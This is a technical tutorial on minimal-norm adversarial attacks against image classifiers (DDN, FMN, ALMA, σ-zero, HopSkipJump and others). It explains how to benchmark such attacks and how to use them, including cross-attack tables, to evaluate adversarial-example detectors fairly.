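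The ℓ2 formula needs changes for other norms. Under ℓ∞ only the largest change counts, so ordinary gradient descent would keep reducing the change to one pixel while changes to others grew. According to *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019), the ℓ∞ version penalises the part of every change that exceeds a threshold τ. The attack lowers τ and repeats until it can no longer find a solution. The ℓ0 version runs the ℓ2 attack, restores the pixels that contribute least to their original values and prevents them from being changed again. It repeats this until the ℓ2 attack fails. The remaining set of pixels is hard to reduce further, but a different, smaller set may exist.

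EAD, the elastic-net variant of Carlini–Wagner, adds an ℓ1 term to the squared ℓ2 term, which favours perturbations that change fewer pixels.

### DDN and FMN: adjusting the radius

The decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN), which Rony and colleagues introduced in 2018, does without the weight c. It handles the direction of the perturbation and its length separately. Starting with a length ε of 1, it repeats these steps:

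1. Add to the perturbation a step of length α in the direction that most increases the cross-entropy loss.
2. If the current image already fools the classifier, multiply ε by 1 − γ. If not, multiply it by 1 + γ.
3. Rescale the perturbation to have length exactly ε, and clip the pixels to their valid range.

Rony and colleagues set γ to 0.05, so the perturbation's length changes by 5% at each step. The step size α shrinks from 1 to 0.01 during the run. Because α sets the length of each step, it does not matter that the cross-entropy gradient is tiny at first and large later.

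In the linear example, the first step already gives the right direction. The length goes to 1.05, which fools the classifier, then to 0.9975, which does not, then to 1.0474, which does. Every pair of steps multiplies the length by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975. By step 39, the smallest successful perturbation has length 1.001, compared with the true minimum of 1. The attack has to keep the smallest successful perturbation it has found, since the last one it tried may have failed.

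DDN also rounds the image to 8-bit values during the search. With 100 iterations, it attacked the 1,000 ImageNet photographs in under ten minutes, and its perturbations were on average smaller than Carlini–Wagner's. It failed on 0.4% of the photographs with 100 iterations and on none with 300.

DDN works only for ℓ2. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), from Pintor and colleagues, extends the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. It treats ε as an upper limit on the size of the perturbation, so the perturbation can also be smaller. Always stretching the perturbation to the full size makes it hard to explore nearby solutions, especially ones that change few pixels. The limit changes according to three rules:

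- If the attack has not yet succeeded, ε becomes the current size plus an estimate of the remaining distance, f(x + δ) divided by the dual norm of the gradient.
- If the current image fools the classifier, ε shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ, or to the size of the best successful perturbation if that is smaller.
- If an earlier image fooled the classifier but the current one does not, ε grows by a factor of 1 + γ.

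FMN then takes a step that lowers f and brings the perturbation back within the limit. It does this by scaling the perturbation down under ℓ2, clipping each change to at most ε under ℓ∞, and keeping only the ε largest changes under ℓ0. In the linear example, the first estimate of the distance is 5/5 = 1, which is already correct. In a neural network the estimate is only rough, and the image moves back and forth across the boundary as ε changes. Both γ and the step size decrease during the run, so these movements shrink and the search can settle. The attack can also start from an image of another class and use a binary search to find a point near the boundary.

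FMN works like PGD, but it adjusts the limit on perturbation size as it runs. Pintor and colleagues found that it rarely needed more than 100 steps to get close to its final result. It did slightly worse than some rivals on certain adversarially trained MNIST networks. They suggested that this was because noisy gradients and flat regions around the original image give the first steps little guidance.

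In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) made FMN's previously fixed loss, optimisation algorithm and step-size schedule interchangeable. They tune the settings on each classifier by trying a few, predicting which others might give a smaller median perturbation, and testing those. This tuning requires extra runs for every new classifier. Scionis and colleagues instead created APGDmin by giving a moving budget to APGD, the self-tuning version of PGD in AutoAttack.

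### ALMA and PDPGD: adjusting the weight

Another way to speed up Carlini–Wagner is to keep the penalty but adjust its weight during a single run. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) does this with ALMA, which adapts a standard technique for constrained optimisation.

ALMA first divides f by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Call the result d. Like f, it is negative only when the answer is wrong, but multiplying all the scores by ten leaves it unchanged. This matters because some classifiers produce scores so large or small that gradients become useless. ALMA then minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty P:

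- if d ≥ 0, P = μd + μρd² + ρ²d³/6
- if d < 0, P = μd / (1 − ρd)

Here μ is the weight and ρ controls how sharply the penalty rises. After each iteration, ALMA computes the slope of P at the current d and moves μ towards that slope. With μ = ρ = 1, the slope is 2.125 at d = 0.5, where the classifier is still correct, and 0.44 at d = −0.5, where the classifier is wrong. The weight therefore rises until the attack succeeds and falls afterwards, which lets the perturbation shrink.

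Setting μ to the slope made it fluctuate, so Rony and colleagues smoothed it. In runs of 1,000 iterations, the new μ is 90% of the old μ plus 10% of the slope, which gives 1.11 in the first case and 0.94 in the second. For one handwritten digit, smoothing reduced the final ℓ2 perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71. If ten iterations pass without a success or a clear fall in d, ALMA raises ρ by 20%. A higher ρ makes success more likely but tends to make the perturbation larger.

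ALMA needs no special projection for each norm, so it also works with measures of visible difference, such as the CIEDE2000 colour-difference formula. With 1,000 iterations, its ℓ1 and ℓ2 versions found an adversarial example for every image that Rony and colleagues tried from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The ℓ1 version of FMN failed on about 5% of MNIST images with 1,000 iterations and on about 30% with 100. On ImageNet, ALMA's typical ℓ1 perturbation shrank from 19.8 after 100 iterations to 12.1 after 1,000, so a tester who stopped at 100 would have made the classifiers look much more robust than they were.

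Primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD) also adjusts a weight, here called λ, as it goes. In outline, it works with

size of δ + λ · f(x + δ)

and alternates between two updates. One changes δ to make this sum smaller. The other raises λ if the classifier is still right and lowers it if the classifier is wrong. In the linear example, with squared ℓ2 length as the size, the two updates balance at λ = 0.4. Below that value the perturbation stops short of the boundary, so λ rises. Above it the perturbation goes too far, so λ falls. Carlini–Wagner would have to find 0.4 by repeating the whole attack with different weights.

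"Proximal" refers to how PDPGD shrinks the perturbation. Norms such as ℓ0 and ℓ1 have jumps or sharp corners where no gradient exists, so PDPGD takes a gradient step on f alone and then shrinks the perturbation separately. Suppose the changes to three pixels are 0.30, −0.20 and 0.05. Under ℓ1, a shrinking step of 0.1 moves each change towards zero by 0.1, stopping at zero, which gives 0.20, −0.10 and 0. Under ℓ0, the step removes changes below a cutoff and keeps the rest, which could give 0.30, −0.20 and 0. Scionis and colleagues replaced the ℓ0 step with a smoother rule because it led to fewer changed pixels. A simpler related attack, PDGD, handles only ℓ2 and does not need the separate step.

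### σ-zero: counting changed pixels

The ℓ0 norm, which counts changed pixels, is the hardest to minimise with gradients. Changing a pixel by 0.001 adds as much to the count as changing it by 0.9, so making a change slightly smaller does not reduce the norm.

σ-zero gets around this with a smooth approximation to the count:

sum over all input values of δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 contributes 0.996, almost a full count, while a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09. The approximation has a gradient, so the attack can reduce it and f together. The penalty on f stops once the classifier mislabels the input.

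After each step, the attack sets every change below a threshold to zero, because many tiny changes would otherwise remain. The threshold rises when the image fools the classifier, which removes more changes, and falls when it does not. The threshold moves much like the radius in FMN, but it sets the smallest change allowed instead of the number of changes.

The result depends on which pixels the attack settles on early. The attack can change a pixel again after its change has gone to zero, but it may still end up changing more pixels than necessary. Random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong classes can help.

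### Attacks that see only the label

All the attacks so far need gradients, so the attacker must have the classifier's weights. A decision-based attack needs only the predicted class for each image it submits. It starts from an image that the classifier puts in a different class from the original, such as random noise or a picture of something else, and moves towards the original while keeping the predicted class different. It cannot start from the original because small changes there all return the same class, which doesn't show where the boundary is.

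Boundary Attack searches for the smallest perturbation by trial and error. At each step it makes a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the original image about the same, then a small move towards the original. If the classifier is still wrong, the attack keeps the new image; otherwise it discards the image and tries another. It adjusts the lengths of both moves according to how often they succeed. The attack loses most of the information from failed attempts and can need hundreds of thousands of queries.

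HopSkipJump uses the labels more efficiently. Each round has three parts:

1. A binary search between the current image and the original finds a point on the boundary.
2. The attack submits many slightly different versions of that point. By averaging the random changes, with those that give the correct answer counted as negative, it estimates the direction that leads most directly into the wrong region.
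3. It jumps in that direction, halving the jump if the new image is not misclassified, and begins the next round from there.

Jumping away from the boundary changes the angle from which the next binary search approaches the original, so the search can find a closer boundary point. In the linear example, if the attack starts at (−1, 1), the first binary search finds the boundary at (1/3, 1), a distance of 1.67 from the original. If the estimated direction is exact and the jumps have HopSkipJump's usual length under ℓ2 (the current distance divided by the square root of the round number), the next two searches reduce the distance to 1.12 and then 1.04. The true minimum is 1. With a neural network, the estimates are noisy, and each one may take hundreds of queries.

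These attacks keep only misclassified images, so the attacker can stop at any time and still have an adversarial example. If the search ends early, though, the perturbation is larger than necessary.

The Brendel and Bethge attack (BB) starts from a misclassified image and uses gradients to follow the decision boundary. The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), the minimal-norm attack in AutoAttack, stays close to the boundary by repeatedly approximating it as flat, much as DeepFool does. Pintor and colleagues note that both BB and FAB must solve a fairly computation-heavy problem at each step. FAB also needs a gradient for every class, which makes its standard version impractical on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

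### Which attacks are still competitive

DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner are now mainly of historical interest as ways to find the smallest perturbation, though papers on detectors still use them. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues built ensembles from a pool of seven attacks that included neither. They used an automatic procedure to divide a limited number of forward and backward passes among the seven.

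With 12,000 passes available, the procedure gave σ-zero about 70% of them under ℓ0. Under ℓ2, PDGD received about half, followed by ALMA and APGDmin. Under ℓ1 and ℓ∞, most of the passes went to APGDmin, with smaller shares for PDPGD and FMN. DDN received none, which means that it added too little to the other attacks to justify using passes on it, not that it fails.

The compute that attacks use is hard to compare by iterations alone, because the number of passes per iteration varies. For 100 iterations on a ten-class problem, for example, FAB used about 200 forward and 1,000 backward passes, while FMN used 100 of each. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) therefore count every forward and backward pass in *AttackBench*. The compute figures below are typical for one image, without extra restarts.

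| Attack | Norms | Information needed | Typical cost | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | ℓ2, ℓ∞ and others, but not ℓ0 | Gradients for every class | Up to about 100 iterations | Reaches a boundary point that is not the nearest, especially on adversarially trained networks |
| Carlini–Wagner | ℓ0, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Gradients | Tens of thousands of passes | Stops too early, or uses a poor value of c |
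| EAD | ℓ1, mixed with ℓ2 | Gradients | Hundreds to thousands of passes | Same as Carlini–Wagner |
| DDN | ℓ2 | Gradients | 100 to 1,000 iterations, two passes each | Occasionally finds nothing in a short run |
| FMN | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Gradients | 100 to 1,000 iterations, two passes each | Gets poor guidance from flat or noisy gradients; short ℓ1 runs may find nothing |
| ALMA | ℓ1, ℓ2 and measures of visible difference | Gradients | 100 to 1,000 iterations, two passes each | Leaves too large a perturbation after a short run |
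| PDPGD | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Gradients | About 500 iterations, two passes each | The weight swings too far or adapts too slowly if the step sizes are wrong |
| σ-zero | ℓ0 | Gradients | About 500 iterations, two passes each | Settles on an unnecessarily large set of pixels |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ2 | Predicted class only | Up to hundreds of thousands of queries | Runs out of queries while the perturbation is still large |
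| HopSkipJump | ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Predicted class only | Thousands to tens of thousands of queries | Moves in a poor direction because its estimates are noisy |

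## Checking that the perturbations are close to the smallest

A minimal-norm attack returns the smallest perturbation it found, which may be much larger than the smallest one that exists. If it is, the perturbed image may lie well past the decision boundary, or on a part of it far from the original image, and a detector that catches such images could still miss those from a better attack. The detection rate doesn't reveal this problem, so the tester has to check the attack on the classifier before testing the detector.

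### The robustness–perturbation curve

Let d(x) be the size of the perturbation that an attack finds for image x. It is zero if the classifier already gets the image wrong, and infinite if the attack fails. The robustness–perturbation curve is

ρ(ε) = share of test images with d(x) > ε

The classifier's accuracy under perturbations of size at most ε equals its ordinary accuracy at ε = 0 and falls as ε grows. Better attacks give lower curves, and the true curve, which the smallest possible perturbations would give, can never lie above any of them.

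Reading the curve at a single budget can mislead. Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank 20 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers at a range of ℓ2 budgets, and the rank of 17 of them changed by at least five places between budgets.

No attack is best on every image, so the tester can run several and keep the smallest result for each image:

d*(x) = the minimum of d(x) over all attacks in the pool

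Scionis and colleagues call the resulting curve the attack frontier. Suppose three attacks on four images, all of which the classifier gets right, find perturbations of these sizes:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Attack B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Attack C | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | fails |
| Smallest | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

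At a budget of 0.4, half the images appear safe when tested with attack A alone or attack B alone, but only a quarter withstand both.

### Scoring attacks with AttackBench

AttackBench, from Cinà and colleagues, turns the gap between an attack's curve and the frontier into a single number, its optimality. Let ε₀ be the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero, which is 0.8 in the example. Then

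optimality = (ρ(0) · ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − area under the frontier)

with both areas measured from 0 to ε₀. Each area equals the average distance, with anything above ε₀ counted as ε₀. For attack A this is (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.475, and for the frontier it is 0.425. Attack A's optimality is therefore (0.8 − 0.475) / (0.8 − 0.425), or 87%. Attack B scores 80% and attack C scores 20%.

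The index counts attack A's 0.9 on image 4 the same as attack C's failure, so the tester needs to look at success rates as well. The index also depends on which attacks are in the pool. If a fourth attack needed only 0.4 for image 4, attack A's score would drop to 67%, even though its perturbations had not changed. A score near 100% means only that no other attack in the pool did much better.

Cinà and colleagues scored 102 implementations of about 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 classifiers, and a smaller selection on four ImageNet classifiers. They kept the default settings but limited each attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They searched for the smallest perturbation budget that worked for each fixed-budget attack.

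No attack scored 100%. Under ℓ0 on CIFAR-10, σ-zero scored 98% and the next best, FMN, scored 85%. The top attacks were closer together under the other norms, and they included APGD, a fixed-budget attack, when the budget search was added. DeepFool was among the worst under ℓ2, scoring 41% in one software library and 32% in another. A detector paper that uses DeepFool as its only minimal-norm attack may therefore have tested perturbations far from the smallest. However, four of the five CIFAR-10 classifiers had defences, and DeepFool does better on undefended ones.

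Two implementations of the same attack can differ as much as two different attacks. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original code for APGD scored 91%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) library scored about 26%. ART's version starts from five random points at each budget instead of one, so it ran out of passes before trying smaller budgets. On ImageNet the original code did worse, scoring 36% under ℓ2 and 39% under ℓ∞, compared with 96% and 97% for the version in another library, AdvLib. Cinà and colleagues noted that the original used cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib used the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, the same rescaled margin that ALMA uses.

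### Dividing a budget among several attacks

AttackBench gives every attack the same number of passes and scores each one separately. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis et al., July 2026) instead divided a fixed number of passes among seven attacks: σ-zero, FMN, PDPGD, PDGD, ALMA, DDN and APGDmin. In addition to its ordinary run, each attack could make targeted runs at the nine most likely wrong classes, and all but ALMA and DDN could restart from five random points. A single run could use up to 1,000 passes.

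The procedure for dividing the passes is greedy, meaning that it takes the best next step without planning ahead:

1. Start with no passes for any attack.
2. For each run, consider raising its allocation to a higher multiple of 100, and compute how much this would raise the ensemble's average optimality.
3. Divide each gain by the number of extra passes, and make the change with the highest result.
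4. Repeat until the budget is used up or nothing helps.

If 200 passes of FMN would add 2 percentage points and 1,000 passes of APGDmin would add 5, the procedure selects FMN first, because FMN adds twice as much per pass.

Because the procedure counts only what an attack adds to the group, DDN got no passes under ℓ2 even though it came first in AttackBench.

Scionis and colleagues used 17 adversarially trained classifiers to build the ensembles and held out another 13 to test them, with 1,000 images for each classifier. They stopped the procedure at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image, and each larger ensemble extends the smaller one. Average optimality on the held-out classifiers was within 0.4 percentage points of that on the 17, so the ensembles' performance did not depend much on which classifiers they used to build them.

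The table compares the ensembles with AutoAttack on the held-out classifiers. The last two columns give the number of classifiers on which the 12,000-pass ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack.

| Norm | Average optimality, 4,000 passes | Average optimality, 12,000 passes | Whole curve | AutoAttack's standard budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
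| ℓ∞ | 99.3% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The whole-curve comparison somewhat favours the ensembles, because the frontier is built from the same seven attacks as they are. AutoAttack also produces no curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and interpolated between them. The comparison at one standard budget favours AutoAttack, which is designed for that task. Its average lead there under ℓ∞ was still only 0.2 percentage points. AutoAttack has no ℓ0 version to compare with, but the ℓ0 ensemble's optimality was at least 98% on every held-out classifier.

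AttackBench and *Adversarial Frontiers* measure how well attacks find small perturbations that fool a classifier. Neither tests a detector, so a high score does not show whether a detector would flag the resulting images. Detectors often protect classifiers that have not been adversarially trained, and a different division of passes might work better for those classifiers.

### Tuning, restarts and targeted runs

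An attack can perform much worse with its default settings than with tuned ones. Mura and colleagues tuned FMN under ℓ∞ on 12 defended classifiers. They tried 12 combinations of loss function, optimisation algorithm and step-size schedule, with 32 tuning trials for each, and then ran the best ones on new images.

At the standard budgets, the classifiers appeared about 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate under attack with default FMN than with tuned FMN. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy was 63.5% with the default and 59.6% with the best tuned version. For all nine CIFAR-10 classifiers, the best configuration used the DLR loss, whose rescaling lets similar step sizes work for different classifiers.

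Tuning one configuration took about 35 times as long as one run of the attack on the same 128 images. This is practical if the tester tunes on a small batch and then attacks thousands of images. The tuning should minimise perturbation size without using the detector, since an attack tuned to lower the detection rate would be an adaptive attack.

Restarts and targeted runs help when the search settles at a boundary point that is not the nearest. A targeted run steers the search towards one wrong class, but any wrong answer found along the way still counts. In the 12,000-pass ensembles, restarts and targeted runs used more than 70% of the passes under every norm. After an ordinary run has had several hundred passes, starting new runs is usually a better use of compute than extending it.

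### Signs of a failed search

A search has stopped too early if more steps would give clearly smaller perturbations. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) reports that DDN's average ℓ2 perturbation on ImageNet was 1.18 after 20 steps and 0.43 after 100. Comparing separate runs of different lengths tests for this more reliably than watching the end of one run. Attacks such as FMN shrink their steps as they go, so the distance levels off whether or not the search has found a good solution.

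An attack's distances can stop shrinking with more steps while still being far from the smallest possible. Zhang and colleagues ran BIM at several budgets and kept the smallest perturbation that worked for each image. The average distance was 4.90 with both 20 and 100 steps, while their own attack reached 0.28. If two attacks on the same image find perturbations of very different sizes, the larger one is not close to the smallest. Comparing averages can hide such gaps, because each attack may do badly on different images.

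A third sign is that the attack fails even with a very large budget. With no limit on the perturbation, an attack could turn the image into a picture of something else, so an adversarial example always exists. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) removed the limit and ran APGD on ten images for each of six published defences. APGD failed on at least two images for every defence, and on all ten for one of them. They concluded that the original robustness figures for these defences were unreliable.

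They also found simpler faults. The versions of PGD in four popular libraries returned the last image tried, even if it no longer fooled the classifier and an earlier image had. Some classifiers gave gradients of zero, or a loss that changed sharply when the image hardly changed. The tester can check the gradients on a few images before running the full attack.

Two of the defences that Pintor and colleagues examined were detectors, and both had looked strong because of faults like these. The attack on one used only 50 steps and did not rescale the tiny gradients, and about 77% of the images withstood it. With 100 steps and rescaled gradients, only 1% did. For the other detector, a longer search that avoided getting stuck in the "suspicious" class reduced the figure from 75% to 3%. These were fixed-budget attacks, but minimal-norm attacks also depend on gradients and can fail in the same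 ways. Even when a search shows none of these signs, a stronger one can still do better.

### Rounding to 8-bit pixels

Most attacks treat pixel values as continuous, so rounding them to the whole brightness levels of an image file can undo a perturbation that stops right at the decision boundary. If an ℓ2 perturbation of size 0.4 is spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values of a colour photograph, each value changes by about 0.001. That is less than half a brightness level (about 0.002), so rounding would restore the original photograph exactly. Real perturbations are uneven, so rounding removes only part of them.

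Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, measured this effect in 20 published attack tools and found that 14 lost some of their successes. These are the results for four attacks on ImageNet photographs:

| Attack | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | 100% | 10% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 23% |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 28% |
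| BIM | 100% | 100% |

Rounding did not affect BIM's results because BIM changes pixels by whole brightness levels. The attacks ran on different classifiers, so the table can't be used to rank them. The Carlini–Wagner result also looks much worse than expected from earlier work. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes the damage from rounding as slight and reports that the pixel-by-pixel repair never failed. Bu and colleagues only converted each tool's output to whole numbers, as many users would.

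Rounding during the search works better than rounding after it, because later steps can correct for the rounding. Zhang and colleagues tested this with their own attack, which moves along the decision boundary. After 100 steps on ImageNet, the average perturbation was 1.43 when they rounded only at the end and 0.32 when they rounded at every step. Adjusting the length of each step to allow for rounding reduced it to 0.28. For attacks that can't round during the search, *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) describes a way to round afterwards, in which each pixel is rounded up or down depending on the effect on the classifier, instead of always to the nearest value.

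The classifier's numerical precision can also matter, because a point extremely close to the boundary may be classified differently in different number formats. The searches in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) therefore convert every candidate to the deployed classifier's format before testing it.

Skipping the rounding can also make a detector look better than it is. Unrounded adversarial examples can have fractional pixel values, which natural images don't have, so a supervised detector could learn to spot the fractions. If you round only at the end and discard the images that no longer fool the classifier, the remaining images tend to be those that were further past the decision boundary, while the test was meant to cover those close to it.

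### Choosing the attacks

The table lists a reasonable choice of attacks for each norm. The single attacks did best in AttackBench on CIFAR-10, and the grouped attacks are the ones in the 4,000-pass ensembles.

| Norm | Small compute budget | Optimality of the single attack | Large compute budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | 98% | σ-zero, PDPGD, FMN |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD | 93% | APGDmin, PDPGD, FMN |
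| ℓ2 | DDN | 93% | ALMA, PDGD, APGDmin |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD with a budget search | 98% | APGDmin, FMN |

With a small budget:

1. Check on about ten images that the gradients are neither zero nor erratic.
2. Run the single attack with about 2,000 passes per image, using an implementation that did well in AttackBench. Round at every step if possible, and keep the smallest perturbation that still works after rounding.
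3. Confirm that the attack succeeds on almost every image when the perturbation has no size limit.
4. On about 100 images, double the number of steps and also run a second attack from the last column. If either gives much smaller perturbations, test the detector on fewer images and spend the compute on a better search.

With a large budget:

1. Make the same check on the gradients, then run the group with 4,000 passes per image, including restarts and, under ℓ0 and ℓ2, targeted runs as the budget grows.
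2. Keep the smallest perturbation for each image, and extend the runs to 8,000 and then 12,000 passes if the distances are still falling.
3. Tune the loss and step size on separate images, especially if the classifier is unlike those in the published comparisons.
4. Run an attack that needs no gradients, such as HopSkipJump, on a sample of images. All seven attacks in the pool rely on gradients, so if HopSkipJump finds smaller perturbations, the gradients are probably misleading them.

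In both cases, the tester should report the library, loss, number of steps, success rate and median perturbation size with the detection rate. It also helps to save every successful image from every attack, because the detector may catch the one with the smallest perturbation and miss another.

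## Training on one attack and testing on others

The result of testing a detector on one held-out attack may depend heavily on which attack the tester chose. A cross-attack table shows how results vary across attacks. Each row is an attack used for training, each column is an attack used for testing, and each cell gives the detection result for that pair.

### Building the table

With k attacks, the tester trains k detectors and runs k² tests:

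1. Run every attack on the same natural images. Keep all versions of an image in the same split.
2. Train one detector per attack, with the same design and the same amount of data. Tune its settings using only the attack in its own row.
3. Set one threshold per detector from natural validation images, and keep it for the whole row.
4. Test every detector on every attack, using images on which all the attacks succeeded. Record the AUROC and the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate.
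5. Repeat with several random seeds.

The table needs both measures because a detector can score unseen attacks above natural images and still miss them. Sterneck, Moitra and Panda (2021), in *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks*, attached a small detector to one of the layers whose outputs change most under attack. After training on FGSM, the detector had an AUROC of 99.9% on a weak PGD attack but an accuracy of only 50.4%, about the same as guessing. The PGD images scored higher than the natural ones, but almost none reached the detector's threshold of 0.5. About 99% of natural images scored below 0.001 and over 99% of the missed PGD images scored above 0.001, so a threshold set from natural images for a false-positive rate of 1% would have caught nearly all of the missed images.

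### Reading the table

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, published an early set of cross-attack results. Their detector is a small network that reads one of the classifier's hidden layers. These are its accuracies on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, where guessing would give 50%:

| Trained on | FGSM | BIM, ℓ∞ | BIM, ℓ2 | DeepFool, ℓ2 | DeepFool, ℓ∞ |
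|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89% | 84% | 66% | 61% | 80% |
| BIM, ℓ∞ | 88% | 87% | 74% | 66% | 83% |
| BIM, ℓ2 | 63% | 61% | 90% | 78% | 69% |
| DeepFool, ℓ2 | 84% | 81% | 88% | 85% | 83% |
| DeepFool, ℓ∞ | 89% | 89% | 87% | 81% | 91% |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows how well each detector learned the attack it was trained on. A low value there can mean that training failed, even if the attack is detectable. When Metzen and colleagues trained a detector on ℓ2 BIM with a budget of 400 (on pixel values from 0 to 255), it did no better than guessing. A detector trained on the same attack with a budget of 1,200 was 78% accurate on images made with the budget of 400, so the smaller perturbations were detectable.

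To measure how much is lost in transfer, compare cells in the same column:

transfer loss from attack i to attack j = result in row j, column j − result in row i, column j

Transfer between FGSM and ℓ2 DeepFool is asymmetric. The detector trained on FGSM drops 24 percentage points, from 85% to 61%, when tested on ℓ2 DeepFool, while the one trained on ℓ2 DeepFool drops only 5 points, from 89% to 84%, when tested on FGSM. Small differences mean little because the test set had only 500 photographs. For example, the detector trained on ℓ∞ DeepFool did two points better on ℓ∞ BIM than the one trained on ℓ∞ BIM, but this could be chance.

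Comparing cells along a row is misleading, because some attacks are harder to detect even after training on them. Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, trained several detectors on FGSM and tested them on other attacks. The LID detector had an AUROC of 95.4% on DeepFool for CIFAR-10, but only 52.3% for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Training LID on DeepFool itself gave the same two figures, so the low CIFAR-100 score reflects LID's inability to detect DeepFool on that dataset rather than a failure of transfer.

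The figures match exactly because this version of LID used only the classifier's last hidden layer, so the logistic regression received a single number per image. With one input, the regression can reverse the order of the images but cannot otherwise change it, and AUROC depends only on that order. The threshold could still have failed to transfer to other attacks.

The lowest value in a row matters more than the average, because an attacker can choose the attack. If a column has low values everywhere except on the diagonal, detectors can learn to catch that attack but rarely do so without training on it.

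### Two traces of an attack

A detector trained on one attack can fail on another because attacks leave different traces. Fixed-budget attacks often overshoot the decision boundary and tend to disturb the pixels and the classifier's internal outputs, with the disturbance growing as the perturbation gets larger. Minimal-norm attacks stop at the boundary, so they tend to leave the image closer to it than most natural images are.

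The linear example from the section on minimal-norm attacks gives these values:

| Image | Size of perturbation | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0 | 5 |
| Minimal-norm attack | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed-budget attack | 2 | 5 |

A detector trained on the fixed-budget image can't use the margin, because the natural image has the same margin. It has to use the disturbance, and might set its threshold halfway between the two images, at 1. The minimal-norm image is then right at the threshold, and the detector would miss any image that needed a smaller perturbation.

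A detector trained on the minimal-norm image could use either trace. If it flags disturbances above 0.5, it also catches the fixed-budget image, but if it flags margins below 2.5, it misses that image. With a larger budget, the margin would exceed 5, and the margin-based detector would rate the adversarial image as less suspicious than the natural one.

Under this explanation, detectors trained on fixed-budget attacks should do worse on minimal-norm attacks, especially if the training budget was large. Detectors trained on minimal-norm attacks could transfer very well or very badly, depending on the trace they learned, so their results are a weaker test of the explanation.

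### Evidence for the two traces

The effect of perturbation size is well supported. Sterneck and colleagues trained detectors on PGD attacks with different perturbation budgets, the largest 64 times the smallest. With VGG19, a standard image classifier, the detector trained on the weakest attack had a perfect AUROC on all the stronger ones, but the detector trained on the strongest attack had an AUROC of only 62% on the weakest.

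Metzen and colleagues found the same pattern within each attack. Detectors trained on small perturbations worked on large ones, but not the reverse. The two papers define attack strength differently: Sterneck and colleagues call an attack strong if its perturbations are large, while Metzen and colleagues call it strong if it fools the classifier and is hard to detect. This is why Metzen and colleagues' summary, that transfer works best from stronger attacks to weaker ones, sounds like the opposite of Sterneck and colleagues' conclusion.

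Sterneck and colleagues did not test a minimal-norm attack. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis*, tested three attacks of this type. Their detector treats the outputs of five blocks of the classifier as words in a sentence and passes them to a small network designed for classifying text. These are some of its AUROCs on CIFAR-100, with a ResNet-34 classifier and budgets on pixel values from 0 to 1:

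| Trained on | PGD, 0.02 | PGD, 0.031 | AutoAttack, 0.031 | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 0.02 | 99.5% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% | 88.4% | 84.1% |
| PGD, 0.031 | 94.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 71.7% | 63.8% |
| AutoAttack, 0.031 | 91.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70.2% | 62.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 79.7% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 100% | 65.9% | 60.0% |
| DeepFool | 97.7% | 91.7% | 34.8% | 99.0% | 94.5% | 91.7% |
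| EAD | 94.2% | 94.8% | 48.0% | 97.7% | 92.5% | 94.4% |

The PGD rows fit the prediction. Training with the smaller budget raised the AUROC on DeepFool from 71.7% to 88.4%, and on EAD from 63.8% to 84.1%. Reducing the training budget for FGSM or AutoAttack also helped, but only by one to three points.

The DeepFool row shows why averages can mislead. Its average AUROC over all 11 attacks in the full table was 85.6%, but its AUROC on AutoAttack was only 34.8%, well below guessing. We would expect this if the detector had learned to look for images near the boundary, since AutoAttack can push images deep into the wrong class. Ma and colleagues' uncertainty detector failed in the same way on a long run of BIM.

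Wang and colleagues recommend combining a detector trained on DeepFool with one trained on PGD, especially for datasets with many classes. In this table, each detector does well where the other does poorly. But if the combination raises an alarm whenever either detector does, its false-positive rate can be as high as the sum of their individual rates, so the tester would need to reset the thresholds.

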